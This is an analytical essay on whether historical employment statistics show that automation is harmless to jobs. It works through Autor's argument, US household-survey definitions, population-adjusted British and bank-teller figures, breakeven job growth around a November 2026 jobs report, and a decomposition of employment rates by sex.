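# How far historical employment statistics show that automation is harmless

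## The argument from history and the statistics it uses

Automation is the use of machines, and more recently software, to do tasks that people would otherwise do. For about two centuries people have warned that it would put large numbers of people out of work. In the early nineteenth century the Luddites, English textile artisans, tried to destroy some of the machines that threatened their trade. In February 1961 TIME magazine ran a story on "The Automation Jobless", and in 1964 President Lyndon Johnson set up a national commission because productivity was rising so fast that it might outrun the demand for labor. Employment kept growing anyway. Many economists and commentators infer from this that automation is harmless to employment as a whole, and some extend the inference to artificial intelligence.

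The MIT economist David Autor made the strongest version of this argument in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). He points out that the US employment-to-population ratio (the share of adults with a paid job) rose over the twentieth century, while the unemployment rate (the share of the labor force that is out of work and looking for it) moved with the business cycle and showed no apparent long-run increase. Machines took over a great deal of work in the same period. Agriculture employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, and Autor attributes most of that fall to technology. If labor-saving machines reduced the total amount of work available to people, the employment ratio should have fallen over the century or the unemployment rate should have risen.

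Autor also explains why this outcome need not be luck. Most jobs consist of many tasks, and a machine that takes over some of them usually raises the value of the rest. He illustrates this with the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, production is a chain of steps, and one failed step ruins the product. A careful worker at the last step adds little value while most of the other steps are unreliable, but much more once machines make them reliable.

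Growth in consumption has also helped sustain demand for labor. Autor estimates that an average American worker in 2015 could have matched the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. Few people would choose to do so, because their wants have grown along with their incomes. Johnson's commission had reached a similar conclusion in 1966, that "technology eliminates jobs, not work".

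Autor acknowledged limits to this argument. A construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will generally see his wages fall. Newcomers can crowd into the tasks that machines leave to people and hold down pay, and consumers may or may not buy more of a product as it gets cheaper. Autor also accepted that we cannot tell from past experience how employment will respond to AI and robotics, which might replace labor on an unprecedented scale, and he wrote that no economic law guarantees every adult a living. In *The labor market impacts of technological change* (2022), he reported that economists' traditional optimism about technology had eroded, and he called the current period an era of AI uncertainty.

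### The versions in circulation

Writers who repeat the argument often rest it on a different statistic from Autor's, and the weak point moves with the statistic.

Some versions of the argument rely on the number of jobs. Quartz (2026) wrote in April that waves of automation create more jobs than they eliminate. *The jobs apocalypse* (The Economist, 2026) cited the growth of British employment during the Industrial Revolution, and Autor mentions that the number of American bank tellers rose modestly after cash machines arrived. But a growing population adds jobs whatever machines do, so testing this version requires dividing the number of jobs by the population.

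Employment rates already account for population size. Autor relies mainly on such rates, and The Economist uses one when it reports that a record share of working-age people in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have jobs. But these rates also rise when women move from unpaid work at home into paid jobs. Autor writes that the American ratio rose "even as women moved from home to market", which presents the women as additional workers the economy managed to absorb. Their arrival also helped push the ratio up, though, so testing the argument from employment rates means separating the trends for women and men.

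The unemployment rate is the easiest statistic to quote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited the similar American rates in March 2020 (4.4 percent) and March 2026 (4.3 percent) as a reason to doubt predictions of mass joblessness. The rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work, so testing this argument requires counting them too.

A newer version of the argument is about occupations. Lichtenberg (2026), in *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic*, repeated Bank of America's claim that 60 percent of today's jobs did not exist in 1940. That share could be high whether the total amount of work grew or shrank. We can learn from it only by tracking how workers moved between sectors and what the new work replaced.

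### How a household survey produces the figures

American employment and unemployment rates come from the Current Population Survey, which the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency for labor data. According to the agency's *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, interviewers contact about 60,000 eligible households each month, containing roughly 110,000 people, and ask what each member did during one reference week, usually the week that includes the 12th. They ask whether the person did any work for pay or profit, whether the person was temporarily absent from a job, what the person did in the last four weeks to find work, and whether the person could have started a job if offered one. They do not ask whether anyone is unemployed. Instead, a computer applies fixed definitions to the answers and classifies everyone aged 16 or over as employed, unemployed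 or not in the labor force. Statisticians then weight the sample to match the country's population by age, sex, race, ethnicity and state.

According to *Current Population Survey*, a chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of methods, paid employees count as employed if they worked at least one hour in the week, and a person with two jobs is counted once. People on vacation, on strike or at home ill also count as employed, as do those who work 15 hours or more without pay in a family business. To count as unemployed, a person must lack a job, be available for work and have searched actively in the previous four weeks, though people awaiting recall from a temporary layoff need not search. Reading job postings does not count as an active search. Everyone else is outside the labor force, including students, retired people, parents at home, and people who want a job but have stopped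 looking. The survey excludes people in prisons and nursing homes, and active-duty military personnel.

For October 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives a population of 275.7 million, of whom 163.6 million were employed, 7.07 million were unemployed and 105.0 million were outside the labor force. The standard statistics are ratios of these counts.

| Statistic | Definition | October 2026 |
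|---|---|---|
| Headcount employment | People with a paid job | 163.6 million |
| Employment-to-population ratio | Employed ÷ population aged 16 and over | 163.6 ÷ 275.7 = 59.3% |
| Labor force participation rate | (Employed + unemployed) ÷ population aged 16 and over | 170.7 ÷ 275.7 = 61.9% |
| Unemployment rate | Unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed) | 7.07 ÷ 170.7 = 4.1% |

Economists often restrict these figures to people of prime age, 25 to 54, to limit the influence of schooling and retirement, and this changes the figures substantially. The prime-age employment-to-population ratio was 80.7 percent in November 2026, according to Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026).

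Of the three rates, only the unemployment rate has a denominator that shrinks when people give up looking for work, so it can fall even when employers cut jobs. In November it fell to 4.0 percent although employers cut 6,000 jobs. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributed the fall to people dropping out of the labor force, which shrank by about 178,000, and *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that participation slipped to 61.8 percent.

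One month of data is weak evidence of a trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change in household-survey employment as statistically significant only if it reaches about 650,000. Berger thinks the labor force is probably not shrinking yet. The 6,000 lost jobs come from a different survey, of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. That survey omits farm workers and most of the self-employed, and it counts jobs, while the household survey counts people.

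Another problem with long historical comparisons is that the household survey began in 1940, so any American series covering the whole twentieth century joins it to older records that used different definitions.

### Hours and income

Because one paid hour makes a person employed, the employment-to-population ratio would stay the same if every worker in the country moved from full-time to half-time. Nor does the ratio depend on what anyone earns. Two lines of arithmetic bring in what is missing:

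total hours = population × employment rate × hours per worker

labor income = total hours × hourly wage

In October, 163.6 million people were employed, and private employers reported an average week of 34.4 hours and average pay of $38.00 an hour. Multiplying employment by average hours gives about 5.63 billion hours of work a week, and multiplying that by average pay gives about $214 billion of weekly labor income. Both totals are approximate because the hours and pay cover only private nonfarm jobs, while the headcount also includes government employees, farm workers and the self-employed.

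For small changes, the percentage change in total hours is about the sum of the percentage changes in population, the employment rate and hours per worker. Suppose that in a year the population grows by 1 percent, the employment rate rises by 0.2 percent and hours per worker fall by 0.5 percent. Total hours then grow by about 0.7 percent. Hours per inhabitant fall by about 0.3 percent, but someone who looked only at total hours, or only at the employment rate, would conclude that work was becoming more plentiful.

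The wage term matters because automation could harm workers without changing any employment statistic. In a conversation with Jon Stewart that The Singju Post transcribed, Autor said that people should fear a shortage of jobs less than a future of jobs that need no expert labor, and he pictured everyone carrying boxes from the delivery truck to the front door. In that future the employment rate could be as high as ever, but hourly wages would be lower.

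### Counterfactuals, confounders and mediators

Both equations hold by definition. They split a change into parts but cannot show what caused any part. Finding the cause requires a counterfactual, which is what the series would have been without automation, all else being the same. The effect of automation is the difference between the observed series and this counterfactual, which can never be observed.

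A hypothetical town has 1,000 adults, and 600 of them have paid jobs. Over twenty years its mill installs machines, and by the end the town has 1,500 adults and 900 jobs. The number of people with jobs has risen by half and the employment rate is still 60 percent, so the machines look harmless on either measure. But suppose women were entering paid work throughout those years, and without the machines 70 percent of adults, or 1,050 people, would have had jobs. Then the machines reduced employment by 150 jobs. Or suppose that without them the mill would have lost its customers to a rival, leaving only 750 people in work. Then the machines increased employment by 150 jobs. The town's statistics are the same in both cases, so they can't show which effect the machines had.

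Women's entry into paid work is a confounder in this example, a factor other than automation that changed the employment figures and can be mistaken for automation's effect or hide it. An analyst should remove its influence. A mediator is a change that automation itself helped cause, so removing it also removes part of the effect being measured. If cheaper cloth left the town's residents with money to spare, and they spent it in new cafés that hired 100 people, an analyst who subtracted those jobs as an unrelated trend would understate the machines' contribution to employment.

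The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the original town of 1,000 adults loses 60 of its 600 jobs to machines, and the 60 workers move away with 40 other adults from their households. The town now has 540 jobs and 900 adults. Its employment rate is still 60 percent despite the lost jobs, because the number of adults fell by the same proportion.

Other influences on employment are seldom fully separate from technology. Autor notes that advances in communications technology made it feasible for firms to coordinate production in distant places, so some of the effect on American employment that economists attribute to Chinese imports after 2001 is an effect of technology. He concludes that isolating the "pure" effect of any one factor is difficult both in theory and in the data. Shorter working hours are also partly an effect of technology, since machines helped to raise incomes and people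 took some of the gain as leisure. For factors like these, it is safer to calculate the result both with the factor removed and with it left in, and to treat the answer as a range.

### The order of work

"Harmless" can mean several things. The claim worth testing is that, over the long run, automation has not reduced the amount of paid work available relative to the population, or the income people earn from that work. "Harmless" cannot mean that automation hurt nobody, since even Johnson's commission, which was confident about employment in general, thought the disruption severe enough to recommend a guaranteed minimum income for every family.

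The next step is to adjust the series for one influence at a time, roughly in the order of the two equations: population, women's entry into paid work, people who stopped looking, hours, wages, and finally the shifts between sectors that the totals don't show. The result is a cleaner record of what happened, but it still doesn't show what would have happened without automation. Estimating automation's own effect therefore requires other evidence, such as comparisons between places or industries that automated more and those that automated less.

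The historical result has to be established before it makes sense to ask whether it transfers to transformative AI, which means AI able to do most or all economically valuable tasks, with effects at least on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Tractors and cash machines each took over a limited set of tasks. In the O-ring model, workers gain from automation because they still do some of the tasks, so a technology able to do every task would remove the reason for the gain. Quartz added a similar caveat to its version of the argument, and The Economist conceded that advances in AI could make today's data obsolete.

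Autor wrote in 2015 that if machines made human labor superfluous, society would have vast wealth and a serious challenge in deciding who owns it, because market economies distribute income mainly through the scarcity of labor. He did not think that point was near, because tasks requiring flexibility, judgment and common sense remained very hard to automate. That is a premise about what machines can do, and employment statistics cannot confirm it.

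## Dividing job counts by population

The number of jobs grows with the population whatever machines do, so the argument from history has to be based on the share of people in work. Several choices in calculating that share can change the result.

The share of people in work depends on which population the job count is divided by. In a village of 100 people, where 60 are aged 16 or over and 45 of them have jobs, the share is 45 percent of all villagers, or 75 percent of those aged 16 and over. If the villagers then have 20 babies, the first figure falls to 37.5 percent and the second stays the same, although nobody has lost a job. Modern employment rates leave children out for this reason. This works badly for periods when many children worked, because their jobs are counted but they are missing from the population.

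### British employment from 1760 to 1860

The Economist supported its argument with a count: the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, an increase of 167 percent. Over almost the same period the population of Great Britain (England, Wales and Scotland) grew by 201 percent. Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen (2011), in *The Sectoral Distribution of the Labour Force and Labour Productivity in Britain*, put it at 7.67 million in 1759, and *The social implications of demographic change* gives a consistent 7.5 million for 1750. By the census of 1861 it had reached 23.05 million, according to Vision of Britain's *Great Britain Country (Dep)*. Dividing the jobs by the people gives:

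1760: 4.5 ÷ 7.67 = 58.7 percent

1860: 12 ÷ 23.05 = 52.1 percent

On these figures, population growth accounts for all of the increase in jobs, and the share of people in work fell by about a ninth. If the share had stayed at 58.7 percent, about 13.5 million people would have been working at the end of the period, 1.5 million more than actually were.

The answer depends on whether we use the same territory at both dates. The next table divides the same two job counts by other populations. The figures for England and Wales come from Seattle Central College's *Population of England and Wales 1700*. The figure for the United Kingdom, which then included all of Ireland, comes from the website Tacitus.nu.

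| Territory | Population around 1760 | Population in 1861 | 4.5 million as a share | 12 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 7.67 million | 23.05 million | 58.7% | 52.1% |
| England and Wales | 6.67 million | 20.07 million | 67.5% | 59.8% |
| United Kingdom with Ireland | – | 29.1 million | – | 41.2% |

The share fell by about 11 percent in both Great Britain and England and Wales when the boundaries stay the same throughout. Comparing Great Britain at the start with England and Wales at the end gives a small rise, from 58.7 to 59.8 percent, and comparing it with the whole United Kingdom at the end gives a large fall, to 41.2 percent.

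It is easy to divide the jobs in one territory by the population of another, because the standard British figures change territory over time. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) uses data for England up to 1700, for Great Britain from 1700 to 1870, and for the United Kingdom after that. Ireland had over 30 percent of the United Kingdom's population before the famine of 1846 and less than 10 percent by 1920, so including it changes the trend as well as the level. The Bank of England adjusts its long-run figures to remove such breaks. An analyst can divide *Employment in the United Kingdom (EMPUKA)* by *Population in the United Kingdom (POPUKA)*, two of the Bank's series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes on FRED. The Bank tells users to check the assumptions behind these series, since other assumptions might often be appropriate.

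The assumptions matter most for the early years. Britain held its first census in 1801, so every employment figure for 1760 is an estimate. Broadberry and his co-authors estimate the labor force from the population. They assume that 37.5 percent of people were under 16 and did not work, and that among everyone older, 97 percent of men and 42 percent of women worked. For 1759 this gives a labor force of 3.3 million, far below The Economist's 4.5 million.

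Their method suits their purpose of measuring output per worker, but it cannot test whether machines put people out of work, because it assumes that the labor force is a fixed share of the population. That share is about 43 percent in 1700, 1759 and 1801. The apparent collapse in employment by 1851 comes from a figure that does not follow their own rule. They print a labor force of 6.9 million, or 33 percent of the population, but the rule would give about 9.0 million.

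Leigh Shaw-Taylor, a historian at Cambridge, thinks more women worked in the eighteenth century than this rule allows. His estimate, quoted in About Manchester, is that 60 to 80 percent of adult women were in the labor force in 1760 and 43 percent in 1851. The University of Cambridge's *'Nation of makers'* says his project uses more than 160 million records, but its researchers have yet to add data on women from before the nineteenth century, so the 1760 range is rough. Using that range in the rule raises the 1759 labor force to between 3.8 and 4.2 million. A count of 4.5 million probably includes working children.

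The 1760 figures are too uncertain to establish that the share of people in work fell. If 4.0 million people had jobs in 1760, the share did not change, and if only 3.3 million did, it rose. Even starting from 3.3 million, population growth alone would have raised the number of people with jobs to about 10 million by 1861, so it explains most of the increase on any of these estimates.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

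The number of bank tellers also needs to be divided by the size of the labor force. Autor reported that the number of American tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, while banks installed hundreds of thousands of cash machines. The labor force grew from about 107 million to about 154 million over the same period, so the number of tellers per 10,000 members of the labor force fell from 47 to 36, or by 24 percent. Keeping pace would have required about 720,000 tellers in 2010. Autor himself noted that tellers' share of employment had declined.

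He also explained why the number did not fall. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Between 1988 and 2004 the number of tellers per branch fell by more than a third, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent. These changes almost cancel, since a cut of one third and an increase of 40 percent leave 2/3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.93 times as many tellers. But deregulation in the same period also allowed banks to open more branches, so an analyst who credits every new branch to cash machines overstates how many jobs the machines created.

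Accounts of bank tellers usually stop in 2010, but by 2023 the number of tellers had fallen to about 350,000, or 21 in every 10,000 members of the labor force, less than half the 1980 share. Cash machines had taken over only one of the teller's tasks, but mobile banking let customers avoid the branch altogether, which removed much of the need for tellers. Teller numbers in either period are a poor guide to the total amount of work, since former tellers may have found other jobs. Still, the rise to 2010 is weak evidence that automating an occupation's tasks leaves the occupation safe.

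### Breakeven employment growth

Population growth also affects how to read monthly job figures. Breakeven employment growth is the number of jobs an economy must add each month to keep its unemployment rate steady. It is the difference between the number of jobs that arriving graduates and immigrants need and the number that retiring workers free up. The economist Justin Wolfers (2026) wrote in *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?* that the figure was about 100,000 jobs a month for decades.

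For small changes the calculation is:

breakeven growth ≈ people employed × (growth rate of population + growth rate of participation)

In October 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that the population aged 16 and over had grown by 128,000 in a month. For 59.3 percent of the additional people to have jobs, the same share as in the rest of the population, the economy needs about 76,000 more jobs. If the participation rate falls by a tenth of a percentage point over a year, the economy needs about 264,000 fewer jobs, or 22,000 fewer a month, and breakeven job growth drops to about 54,000 a month.

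The largest recent change in breakeven job growth came from immigration. In *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou estimated that breakeven growth was highest in 2023, when the economy needed about 250,000 new jobs a month, and that by July 2025 it needed only about 10,000. They estimated that breakeven growth averaged about −3,000 from August to December, which means the economy could lose about 3,000 jobs a month without a rise in unemployment.

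To measure unauthorized immigration, these economists used individual immigration court records that a research center at Syracuse University had obtained through freedom of information requests. They counted entries and deportations, and estimated how many people left on their own, partly from the dates when the government ended temporary protection for particular nationalities. They estimated that 548,000 more unauthorized immigrants left than arrived in 2025, a net outflow about 50 percent larger than the Congressional Budget Office had projected. Where a record lacked an entry date, they used the month the person first received a notice to appear in court. This method may distort the recent rise in recorded entries, but they estimated the effect of that rise at only about 3,000 jobs a month.

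The treatment of participation matters more. The estimate of −3,000 uses a smoothed version of the actual participation rate, which was falling. With participation held constant, breakeven growth was still about 30,000 jobs a month at the end of 2025, down from 160,000 in 2023. The second calculation is safer for measuring AI's effect. If AI discouraged people from looking for work, participation would fall and lower breakeven growth, so weak hiring would look normal and the first calculation would hide part of the effect. The Dallas analysis acknowledges that changing economic conditions are difficult to separate in real time from other reasons for the decline.

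Other estimates vary widely. Wolfers collected several in December 2026, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Welcome to the new zero’*, added two from private forecasters.

| Estimate | Breakeven growth, jobs a month |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City | 77,000 |
| Oxford Economics, August 2026 | 50,000 |
| Brookings Institution and American Enterprise Institute | 20,000 |
| Bank of America | 20,000 |
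| Federal Reserve Board staff | 5,000 |
| Jerome Powell, speaking as Federal Reserve chair in March 2026 | around zero |
| Cheremukhin and colleagues, August to December 2025 | −3,000 |

Part of the disagreement is over how many people live in the United States. Wolfers writes that nobody measures immigration and emigration well, and the household survey does not settle the question because its statisticians update their population totals only once a year, with the January data. The researchers at Brookings and the American Enterprise Institute estimate that more people left the country than arrived in 2025 and expect a larger gap in 2026, so the population may be shrinking.

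### The November 2026 jobs report

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add about 90,000, yet unemployment also fell. Wolfers looked back to 2000 and found only one other quarter of such weak job growth in which unemployment fell.

In the household survey, almost all of the fall in unemployment in November came from a smaller labor force. In October, 7.07 million of the 170.68 million people in the labor force were unemployed. Lichtenberg reported that in November 22,000 more people had jobs and the labor force was 178,000 smaller, which leaves about 6.87 million unemployed, or 4.0 percent. If the labor force had not changed, 7.05 million people would have been unemployed, or 4.1 percent. But the November drop in the labor force followed growth of 906,000 over the previous two months.

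The reported loss of 6,000 jobs also does not establish that payrolls fell. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change in payrolls as statistically significant only when it reaches about 122,000. The first estimate for a month in 2025 differed from the third by 53,000 on average, according to Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026), so revisions could well turn the loss into a gain. Baker (2026), in *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report*, explains why the sign matters so little. The monthly change is the difference between two snapshots of roughly 160 million workers each, and the size of the error depends on the 160 million. When the labor force grew quickly, this error was small compared with the monthly gain, but it can now exceed the gain.

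An average over several months is more informative than a single month's figure. Gould, in *A weakening labor market*, reported that the November release cut September's job gain by 57,000 and October's by 21,000. That leaves gains of 3,000 and 144,000, and with November's loss the three-month average is 47,000 a month. This exceeds most of the breakeven estimates in the table, which is consistent with falling unemployment, but it is below the estimates from Kansas City and Oxford Economics.

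Job seekers can fare badly even when the job market is in balance by this measure. In November, about 28 percent of unemployed Americans had been out of work for 27 weeks or more. Lichtenberg quotes Laura Ullrich, an economist at the job site Indeed, as saying this was the highest share outside a recession since 1950.

### How a shrinking labor force misleads about AI

When the labor force stops growing, both the number of jobs and the unemployment rate become poor measures of AI's effect on employment. Suppose a country has a labor force of 100 million, with 96 million employed and 4 million unemployed. In one year a million employed immigrants leave, and the number of jobs falls by a million. The unemployment rate is still 4.0 percent (4 million out of 99 million).

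One possible explanation is that the emigrants used to rent homes, buy food and pay for haircuts, and the jobs that depended on their spending disappeared when they left. In that case, AI did not cause the loss of the million jobs. Alternatively, employers may have used AI instead of hiring unemployed people to replace the emigrants. Without AI, unemployment would then have fallen to 3 million, or 3.0 percent, so the steady rate would not be evidence that AI had eliminated no jobs.

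Recent American evidence favors the first explanation, at least for immigration. Cheremukhin and his co-authors cite a Dallas working paper which found that, in recent years, each additional unauthorized immigrant worker raised payroll employment by one job. If each departure likewise lowers employment by one job, which the finding does not establish, lower immigration accounts for much of the slowdown in hiring. Baker also saw only limited evidence in the November report that AI was affecting the labor market.

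But these statistics could miss a large effect. In the year to September 2026, employers added an average of 48,000 jobs a month. That is about 200,000 a month below the breakeven figure for 2023, but 28,000 above the estimate from Brookings and the American Enterprise Institute. Even the current estimates differ by up to 80,000 jobs a month, or nearly a million a year. AI could therefore have eliminated or created several hundred thousand jobs in a year without pushing job growth outside the range that some forecaster considers normal.

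### What population growth does not explain away

Dividing by population removes the growth in the number of workers, but defenders of the argument from history can fairly reply that the added workers still needed jobs. Great Britain had about 15.4 million more people in 1861 than in 1759. If the number of jobs had stayed at its 1760 level of 4.5 million, fewer than 20 percent of the population would have been employed a century later, compared with the actual share of about 52 percent. Demand for labor grew almost as fast as supply over a century in which machines took over spinning, weaving and much other work. The growth in jobs is good evidence against the idea that an economy has a fixed number of jobs for machines and people to divide between them.

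Part of the explanation is that newcomers are customers as well as workers. Wolfers argues that immigrants fill jobs but also create them through their spending, so a country with less immigration needs and creates fewer jobs. The same is true of children who grow up and enter the labor market.

Defenders can also argue that technology helped to produce the additional people. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) reports that British population growth rose from about 0.36 percent a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13 percent a year between 1770 and 1820. Statistical models of the earlier economy suggest that it could sustain growth of slightly under 0.5 percent a year without a fall in real wages. By 1820 the population was about 35 percent larger than it would have been at that rate. In the earlier economy, each additional 1 percent of population lowered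 real wages by about 0.7 percent, so the extra 35 percent should have cut them by about a quarter, but they rose slightly.

Broadberry describes a similar contrast over a longer period. After the Black Death, output per person in England rose because the fall in population left each survivor with more land and capital. In the nineteenth century, output per person rose while the population grew rapidly. He cites the economist Simon Kuznets, who regarded this combination as the mark of modern economic growth.

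If this is right, technology added jobs partly by increasing the population, and dividing by population hides that effect. If its population had grown at 0.5 percent a year, Great Britain would have had about 12.7 million people in 1861, some 10 million fewer than the census found. Technology accounts for some of the jobs those additional people held, but not all of them, because Crafts compares whole economies, and trade and better farming changed along with the machines. But a larger population does not make it easier for any one person to find work. The share of people in work therefore remains the right measure of whether automation reduced the work available relative to the population, and in Britain that share was roughly flat or somewhat lower.

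The reply is also weaker for automation than for population growth. An additional worker is also an additional customer, so supply and demand rise together almost automatically. A machine adds to the supply of labor without buying anything. Demand keeps up only if the people who gain from the machine, through lower prices, higher wages or profits, spend the gain on things other people make. Britain therefore shows that an economy can employ a growing population, which is easier than keeping the same people employed while machines take over their tasks.

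## Separating women's entry into paid work

Between 1950 and 2000, the share of American women with a paid job rose from 32.0 to 57.5 percent, while the share of men with one fell from 82.0 to 71.9 percent. The overall employment-to-population ratio rose from 56.1 to 64.4 percent. Before counting that rise as evidence for the argument from history, we need to know how much of it came from women who would have entered paid work regardless of automation.

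### The shift-share formula

A shift-share decomposition splits the change in a total into changes within groups and changes in the sizes of the groups. The overall employment ratio is an average of the ratios for women and men, weighted by their shares of the adult population:

E = w × W + m × M

Here E is the overall ratio, W and M are the ratios for women and men, and w and m are the shares of adults who are women and men. Writing Δ for the change between two years, and averaging each of the other quantities over those two years, gives:

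ΔE = (average w × ΔW) + (average m × ΔM) + (average W × Δw + average M × Δm)

The ΔW part is the contribution of women's employment, and the ΔM part is the contribution of men's. Because women are about half of adults, a one-percentage-point rise in their ratio raises the overall ratio by about half a point. The last bracket measures the effect of changes in the population's mix of men and women. If women have jobs less often than men and become a larger share of adults, the overall ratio falls even if neither sex's ratio changes. Averaging the two years' values makes the parts add up exactly, whereas using only the first year's would leave a remainder.

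### Employment by sex since 1950

The Economic Report of the President's *Civilian labor force participation rate and employment/population ratio, 1950-2000* (2001) gives the three ratios for 1950. They imply that women were 51.8 percent of adults, since only that share makes 32.0 and 82.0 average to 56.1. For 2000, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 110.6 million women and 102.0 million men, so women were 52.0 percent. The decomposition is then:

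Women's employment: 0.519 × 25.5 = +13.2 points

Men's employment: 0.481 × (−10.1) = −4.9 points

Population mix: −0.1 points

These add up to the observed rise of 8.3 points, apart from rounding. The same figures show what the ratio would have been in 2000 if one sex's employment had stayed at its 1950 level:

Women's ratio still 32.0: 0.4797 × 71.9 + 0.5203 × 32.0 = 51.1 percent

Men's ratio still 82.0: 0.4797 × 82.0 + 0.5203 × 57.5 = 69.3 percent

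Without the change in women's employment, about 28 million fewer women would have had jobs in 2000, and the overall ratio would have fallen by 5 points. The fall is 4.7 points if the comparison starts in 1956, the best year of the decade for employment, so the choice of starting year matters little.

The next table repeats the calculation for other years. The last column shows what the overall ratio would have been if women's employment had stayed at 32.0 percent and men's had changed as it actually did.

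| Year | Men | Women | Both | Both, with women at 32.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 82.0% | 32.0% | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| 1964 | 77.3% | 36.3% | 55.7% | 53.4% |
| 1979 | 73.8% | 47.5% | 59.9% | 51.7% |
| 2000 | 71.9% | 57.5% | 64.4% | 51.1% |
| 2025 | 64.8% | 54.9% | 59.7% | 48.0% |

Men's ratio fell by 8.2 points between 1950 and 1979, by 1.9 points over the next two decades, and by 7.1 points after 2000. Women's ratio stopped rising around 2000, so it no longer offset the fall among men.

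Splitting the population by sex does not remove the effect of age. Fullerton (1999), in *Labor force participation*, noted that most of the rise in American participation between 1950 and 1998 came in the 1970s and 1980s. Women's participation rose by 14.2 points in those decades, but the large baby-boom generation was also entering the labor force. Such a large generation raises the employment ratio during its working years and lowers it when it retires, so part of the fall in the ratio since 2000 reflects retirement.

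Prime-age figures avoid most of this problem. Kenworthy (2025) reports in *Employment* that the share of men aged 25 to 54 with a job was around 94 percent in the 1950s and 1960s and 86 percent in 2023. The share of women rose from 35 percent in 1950 to 74 percent in 2000 and 75 percent in 2023. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the combined prime-age rate rose from about 64.5 percent in 1950 to 80.5 percent in 2023. If women's rate had stayed at 35 percent, the combined rate would have fallen to 60.5 percent. This adjusted fall of 4 points is smaller than the fall for all adults.

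### Hours of work by sex

The employment ratio counts part-time and full-time workers equally, so it could misstate how much work women added. Scott Winship of the American Enterprise Institute instead calculated annual hours of paid work per adult in Fusion Magazine's *America is Still Working* (2024), comparing years at similar points in the business cycle.

From 1959 to 1979, hours worked per adult rose by 2 percent, as men's hours fell by 10 percent and women's rose by 36 percent. Two-thirds of the fall in men's hours came from a drop in the share who worked at all during the year, from 85 to 79 percent, and another quarter came from a shorter workweek. More than 80 percent of the increase in women's hours came from a rise in the share who worked, from 43 to 55 percent. These employment shares are higher than the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment ratios because they count anyone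 who worked at some point in the year.

Men's hours fell by 10 percent and women's rose by 36 percent, while the average rose by 2 percent. This implies that women worked about 26 percent of all hours in 1959 (0.74 × −10 + 0.26 × 36 ≈ 2). If women's hours had not changed, hours per adult would have fallen by about 7 percent over those twenty years.

From 1979 to 2000, hours per adult rose by 11 percent to their highest level since the Second World War. The whole increase came from women, whose hours rose by 30 percent. Longer hours among women with jobs, mainly from working more weeks in the year, accounted for 62 percent of women's increase, and the employment ratio does not measure this part. Men's total hours changed little, but Winship found that they fell in every age group. More men were reaching middle age, when men work the most, and this hid the decline.

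After 2000, women's hours no longer made up for the fall in men's hours. Between 2000 and 2019, hours per adult fell by 2 percent among women, 11 percent among men and 7 percent overall.

### Recent claims that use combined rates

Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) wrote in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* that the wave of automation President Johnson's commission had prepared for in the 1960s did not come to pass, and that the employment-to-population ratio was substantially higher than in 1964. The ratio did rise, from 55.7 percent in 1964 to 59.7 percent in 2025, but women's ratio rose by 18.6 points while men's fell by 12.5. If women's ratio had stayed at its 1964 level, the overall ratio in 2025 would have been 50.2 percent, 5.5 points lower than in 1964. The comparison alone therefore cannot show that automation left employment unharmed. Deming and colleagues acknowledge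 that they do not explicitly focus on women's entry or men's exit, and their main subject, turnover between occupations, does not depend on the comparison.

The OECD record that The Economist cited is also a combined rate for men and women, so it can reach a new high while men's employment falls. In a country with equal numbers of each sex, a 6-point rise in women's employment rate and a 4-point fall in men's would raise the combined rate by 1 point. The OECD (2026) also reported record employment of 670 million people in May 2026, up about 26 percent since 2001, but this is a headcount, so part of the increase comes from population growth.

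Kenworthy's comparison of rich democracies suggests that women's entry into paid work contributed to the OECD's record employment rates. He found that men's prime-age employment has declined in other rich countries as well as in the United States. Women's employment kept rising after 2000 in a number of these countries, and by 2023 the United States had fallen from sixth to seventeenth among them in women's prime-age employment. However, men's rates may have stopped falling by the years when the combined rate set records, so some of the recent gains may have come from men too.

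The economist Noah Smith made a similar claim about the United States in "AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs", published in his newsletter Noahpinion in September 2026. He called the prime-age employment rate the best single indicator of how many Americans have jobs and said it was near its all-time high. In 2023, when the rate was about as high as it is now, 75 percent of prime-age women and 86 percent of prime-age men had jobs. The combined rate is near its record because women's rate has more than doubled since 1950, even though men's rate is about 8 points below its level in the 1950s and 1960s.

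This matters less for Smith's conclusion than for the argument from history. He was asking whether AI had reduced employment in the past few years, and women's prime-age rate has barely changed since 2000, so it could not have risen enough in those years to offset a large loss of jobs among men. The employment ratios for all adults have also changed little since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Men's fell from 65.5 percent in 2022 to 64.8 percent in 2025, and women's rose from 54.7 to 54.9 percent. An aging population could account for the fall among men. The Bureau cautions that its 2025 averages are not strictly comparable with earlier years because they leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped data collection.

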